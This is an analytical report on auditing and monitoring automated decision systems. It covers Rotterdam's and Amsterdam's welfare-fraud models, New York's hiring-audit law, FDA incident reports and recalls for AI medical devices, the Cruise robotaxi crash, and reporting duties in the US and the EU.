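Outsiders rarely obtain a whole model. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries. Only Rotterdam handed over a trained model and the code that built it. The city refused to release the training data, but later accidentally included it in the web code of charts it sent.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some investigations involved home visits, and small errors led to cuts in benefits or large repayment demands. The model combined 315 inputs, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

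To isolate the effect of one input, Lighthouse Reports made copies of the data in which everyone had the same value for it. The model flagged people 1.25 times as often when all of them were women as when all of them were men, and about 2.2 times as often when all of them had poor Dutch as when all of them had good Dutch.

The method also separates the effect of one input from the effects of others that accompany it. Parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of 1.7. When the journalists changed the data to give everybody one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the gap came from other inputs that go with being a parent. An auditor with only the scores would have found the factor of 1.7 and might well have blamed parenthood itself.

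Age was by far the most influential input, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

Lighthouse Reports showed that the model treated women as riskier. It did not have the results of past investigations, so it could not compare error rates or show whether flagged women were more likely than flagged men to be innocent. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure supports.

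Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, so the journalists did not stop it. According to a report republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. Rotterdam's code contained a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that it had never used the test.

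### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer one

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model that used 15 inputs, excluding gender and nationality, to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases. It tested the model for bias throughout, and Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for the first version.

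| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The rows disagree because the groups differed in how many applications deserved investigation according to the city's labels. The table implies a share of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If $\pi$ is that share, then

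$$1-\text{specificity}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{sensitivity}.$$

Suppose the model had a PPV of 65% and a sensitivity of 50% for both groups. It would still wrongly flag 24% of the Dutch applicants who needed no investigation and 40% of the non-Dutch ones. An imperfect model can't make all of these measures equal unless $\pi$ is the same in both groups. Amsterdam chose to equalize the measure in the second row, which spreads wrongful investigations evenly across groups. The labels were caseworkers' past judgments, which the city admitted were subjective, so bias may explain part of the difference in $\pi$.

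The city first tried the model on about a year of applications without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. Developers then gave more weight in training to Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. The gap nearly vanished, but full-time parents now fared worse compared with other applicants.

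From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on all incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, and the share that found a problem was barely higher than with human screening. The city shelved the project in late November.

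The pilot probably produced too many investigations because the threshold was too low. More than half the training cases were labeled as deserving investigation, while human screeners had flagged only about 7% of recipients. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. A change in the applicants might have contributed, and so might chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

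Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that the system failed despite years of work and hundreds of thousands of euros. The testing still gave the city a reason to stop after three months, whereas Rotterdam ran its model for about four years. But dropping the model did not make the process fair, because human screening had also been biased and led to more wrongful investigations of women than of men.

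### New York City's mandatory audits

Both Dutch cities cooperated by choice, but New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an independent auditor must test the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary on its website and notify candidates that it will use the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

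The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. Auditors calculate it by sex and by race or ethnicity. The calculation uses no information about who could do the job, so a tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every group.

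Few employers seem to have published audit reports. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found reports from 18 (5%). The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one the law doesn't cover or is ignoring the law.

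In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which was responsible for enforcement, mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

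Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the new commissioner, Sam Levine, has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), he emphasises enforcing existing laws. Unlike outsiders, investigators with subpoenas could find out which employers have a tool that the law covers. Even with a bigger budget for enforcement, the impact ratio would not measure accuracy.

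Illinois regulates AI more directly. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### Objections to outside audits

Companies often keep their code secret for commercial reasons. *Gender Shades* did not need the code because it tested services already on sale, and NIST can test submitted software without publishing how it works. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to finding the cause of a failure than to detecting it. The parenthood result in Rotterdam depended on running the model itself, though an auditor could run a model under a confidentiality agreement.

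Privacy is a stronger objection, since an audit of real errors needs real people's records. To protect those records, Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned only totals. This took a lot of time, and the journalists had to trust the city, which could have sent false numbers. The city also couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of tampering and thinks other public bodies could use the method as a template.

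Auditors can also depend on the companies they audit. In New York the employer hires the auditor, who presumably hopes to be hired again. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Publishing the results helps only if someone competent reads them. The comptroller's second review of 32 audits suggests that spot checks by a regulator would catch many problems. A regulator could also assign auditors instead of letting employers choose them.

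Critics also object that audits measure too little. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm sells auditing software, partly agree. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list the choice of metrics, the groups covered and the reliability of the data among the problems with New York's approach. Their firm might gain from broader requirements, but the criticism is sound. But a narrow finding gives a company something specific to fix, which may be one reason the services in *Gender Shades* improved so quickly.

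Measuring a hiring tool's errors would be much harder than measuring its selection rates, because employers have no performance records for the applicants they rejected (the selective labels problem).

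## Incident reports, recalls and legal duties to report

Monitoring and audits look for errors across many cases, while an incident report starts from a single case in which somebody noticed harm or a near miss and suspected the equipment. Such reports can reveal a rare failure that one hospital would need years to find by counting errors. But when software fails silently, people have little reason to suspect it and file a report.

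### How a report reaches the FDA

Suppose software misses a bleed on a brain scan and the patient dies. If staff suspect the software contributed to the death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If the patient survives with a serious injury, the hospital only has to tell the manufacturer, which then has 30 days to report it to the FDA. If a radiologist catches the mistake in time, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. The table summarises the duties in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

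| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent |
| Importer | To the FDA and manufacturer | To the FDA and manufacturer | To the manufacturer, on the same condition | 30 days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | To the FDA and manufacturer | To the manufacturer | No duty | 10 working days |

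Doctors' offices have no duty to report under these rules, though doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Every deadline runs from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event, so it never begins if everyone attributes the missed bleed to a radiologist's error.

The FDA receives over two million reports a year about medical devices of all kinds, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. It removes trade secrets and personal details and publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. A report can include the device's name, the date, a category (death, serious injury or malfunction), codes for the problem, a written account, and whether the manufacturer examined the device. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists several dozen published fields, but none is for a model's input or output. Readers can therefore learn what the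 software predicted only if the written account includes it.

A report can't establish that the device caused the injury. People can file one on suspicion alone, and US rules let a manufacturer submit a report while denying that its product was responsible. Reports also can't be used to calculate how often such events happen, because many go unreported and the FDA doesn't know how often people use each device.

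Failures are also hard to report when a model gives probabilities. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, give the example of a device that puts a patient's risk of a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly. If it gives 100 patients that risk and only 30 are ill, it is badly calibrated, but a hospital could not report the result for any one of the 70 healthy patients as a malfunction. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, notes that gradual degradation is not a reportable event either.

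### What the reports on AI devices contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar meter that works with a phone app. These products may have more reports because they have more users or makers who report more diligently, not because they are unusually bad. The paper's claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of reports doesn't fit its own table, in which the four most-reported product types account for 82%.

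Many reports lacked basic facts, and more often than reports on other devices did.

| Missing from the report | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The lack of a location in incident reports is especially damaging when a model works at one hospital and fails at another, because an investigator can't check whether the failures come from places that differ from the training data.

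The categories are unreliable too. Two of the 943 reports were in the "death" category. Both concerned users of the blood-sugar meter, but neither written account contained any sign that the meter was involved. In another case, a patient had a negative result from HeartFlow, a heart analysis service, and later developed serious chest pain. A scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors sent the patient for an urgent procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury but, after investigating, attributed the error to an analyst and not the software. Babic and colleagues count the report as misclassified. That is debatable, since the patient received a wrong result either way, and the only investigation they cite is the company's own.

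A system with few incident reports can still have serious failures. A platform that relays patients' heart monitor alarms to staff had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

It is also hard to tell how many of the reports concern a model. In a 2024 study, Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that 108 (25.2%) were possibly related to AI and that 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The share related to AI could therefore be as high as 60%, or well below 25% if many of the possible cases had other causes.

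In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model re-categorise 1,841 reports without seeing the manufacturers' categories. It disagreed with the manufacturer about the type of event in 119 cases. In a sample of disagreements, human reviewers who had a preference chose the language model's answer 88% of the time. One report reclassified from "injury" to "death" described a stroke patient who stopped breathing during an MRI scan. According to the report, a head coil and a badly placed camera kept staff from seeing her distress. The quoted passages mention no prediction by a model. The second most common problem in the language model's coding was a defective component, such as a faulty ultrasound probe, so a count of reports on AI devices is partly a count of hardware failures.

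An earlier study of 266 reports found that 82% involved problems with acquiring the data the AI needed and 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms, according to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. Staff are more likely to report faults they can see, such as a blurred or missing scan, so these percentages don't show how often bad data cause failures compared with bad models.

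### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the device. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury during the device's first three years or so on the market, before AI was added. It received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterward. These reports described injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of which allegedly involved the system showing surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked through one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the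 base of another patient's skull.

Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both sued in Texas. One suit alleges that the product was arguably safer before the company added AI. The other alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps much of the supporting material secret. The software is not the only factor the cases share, because the same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations.

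Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. It told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any alleged injuries.

The number of reports per year rose about ninefold, but the number of operations is unknown, so the rate per operation may not have changed. For example, 8 reports from 3,000 operations is the same rate as 100 reports from 37,500. If use had only doubled, from 1,000 operations a year to 2,000, the rate would have risen almost fivefold. Hospitals may also have become more willing to report, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Even a proven rise in the rate would not show that the AI was responsible,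 because other parts of the software might have changed too.

It is also unclear which function failed. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points, but most of the injury reports are about the position of the instruments. A wrong map of the anatomy could mislead a surgeon about position, but so could a tracking error unrelated to machine learning. To find out, investigators would need the number of operations, the recordings and software logs from those that went wrong, and a comparison with operations in which the AI functions were off. The reports justify collecting that evidence. Until someone does, the lack of proof Integra cites is weak evidence that the system is safe.

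Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of these reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound images, mislabelled parts of the fetus. That report mentioned no harm, and the product's owner said it did not indicate a safety issue. At least 16 other reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, but declined to explain each case fully.

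The FDA may have fewer people to follow up on such reports. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's main unit for assessing these devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The health department said the FDA was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other devices.

### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a report, because the company has accepted that something needs correcting. The product can stay on the market if a software update is enough to correct it. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. The health department "is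 not able to confirm" the study's numbers, a spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025).

Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices that reach the market by the same route. But only about 3% of the AI devices were recalled in their first year. The comparison may exaggerate how early AI devices fail, because most of them were new, and a device that has been on sale for only a year can't yet have been recalled in its third. Lee and colleagues also counted a recall once for each device it covered, so one fault in several related products counts as several recalls.

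Devices without clinical evidence may be more likely to be recalled. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, specialty and period. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link after adjusting for other differences. Of the devices without a clinical performance study, 7.8% were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical device with no reported problems was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely.

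Hardware made a clearer difference. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device but only 2.1% of products that were software alone. Software alone may be safer, but a cracked probe or an overheating battery is also much easier to notice than a model that has begun to miss more cases. Lee and colleagues also point out that their own count excludes software updates that the company did not label as recalls, so a company could correct a model without the fault appearing in these figures.

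### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

After the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, investigators could reconstruct second by second what the car's software had done. When a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, however, regulators did not know at first that the car had then dragged her.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

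Exponent, an engineering firm, examined the car's data for a review that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. The car therefore pulled over to get out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was after a frontal collision with a person. A side camera had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car. Pulling over was the right response to a side collision, so the software did not treat it as an error.

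Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. They met with several agencies that day, including the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. According to the Quinn Emanuel review, the employees tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

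The consequences came over the next year:

- The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they respond after a collision.
- California's utilities commission, which licenses taxi services, imposed a penalty of $112,500 in 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

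Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and bad judgment, and had not found that employees intended to deceive regulators. The later admission makes that conclusion seem too lenient. The fines were for the incomplete disclosures, not the software's error, and were small for a company that had spent billions of dollars. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

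The regulators could correct Cruise's account because the car had recorded the crash, an injured person was at the scene and another agency had seen more of the video. When a hospital's model scores a patient too low, there is often no comparable recording and no one outside the hospital who knows that anything happened.

### Current duties to monitor and report

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The June 2025 version of its order gives them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. A company has to report if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, regardless of fault. This is a better trigger than the one for medical devices, because nobody has to suspect the software first. It works because crashes are hard to miss, unlike wrong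 risk scores, which are usually easy to overlook.

The reporting rules described above are the main duties for medical devices in the United States. Manufacturers can also agree on a change control plan with the FDA that specifies in advance how they may change a model and what tests each new version must pass. The plan covers the company's changes to the model, but not changes in a hospital's patients or records. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

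The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, including hiring, welfare decisions and many medical devices. Suppliers will have to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use the systems will have to monitor them and tell the supplier about risks and serious incidents. A supplier must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

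The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Medical devices in the EU already come under a separate regulation with similar deadlines. Under its trend reporting rule, manufacturers must also tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious on their own, if the rise could affect whether the device's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule suits model errors better than one about single injuries because a faulty model may cause harm through many small mistakes, but it works only if the manufacturer learns of those mistakes.

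Babic and colleagues propose that US manufacturers report every three months on any significant change to a model's training data or to the conditions in which people use it, and on whether similar patients get similar results. These reports would include information that injury reports don't. But Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a manufacturer often doesn't know when a hospital's patients have changed. Hospitals would have to supply the data, and many don't monitor their models closely enough to have it.

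### ECRI's reporting network and its work with the FDA

ECRI, a non-profit organisation that works on patient safety, is trying to fill part of this gap. It has long run a network through which hospitals report problems with medical devices, and in August 2026 it extended the network to capture and investigate errors involving AI (ECRI, 2026). Its president, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that reports had begun to arrive, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

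Schabacker also announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a system for evaluating AI devices in real use, which ECRI (2026) confirmed in a press release on 3 December. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the system, which would measure how devices perform over time where doctors use them. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or hospital names, so it is too early to judge whether the system will work.

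The contract could be more useful than the reporting network. Hospitals can report an AI error to the network only if they have noticed it, so the network will probably miss many of the same failures as the FDA's database. Measuring performance across hospitals could show how many times people used a device and how often it was right, which the TruDi reports did not. To measure how often it was right, the hospitals would also have to establish the correct answers for a sample of patients in whom nobody had noticed a problem.

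Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before buying a device, how they will detect its failures and who has the authority to switch it off. He also doubted that requiring a clinician to look at each X-ray offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often clinicians catch serious errors. Incident reports can't provide that figure, because the errors clinicians miss are the least likely to be reported.
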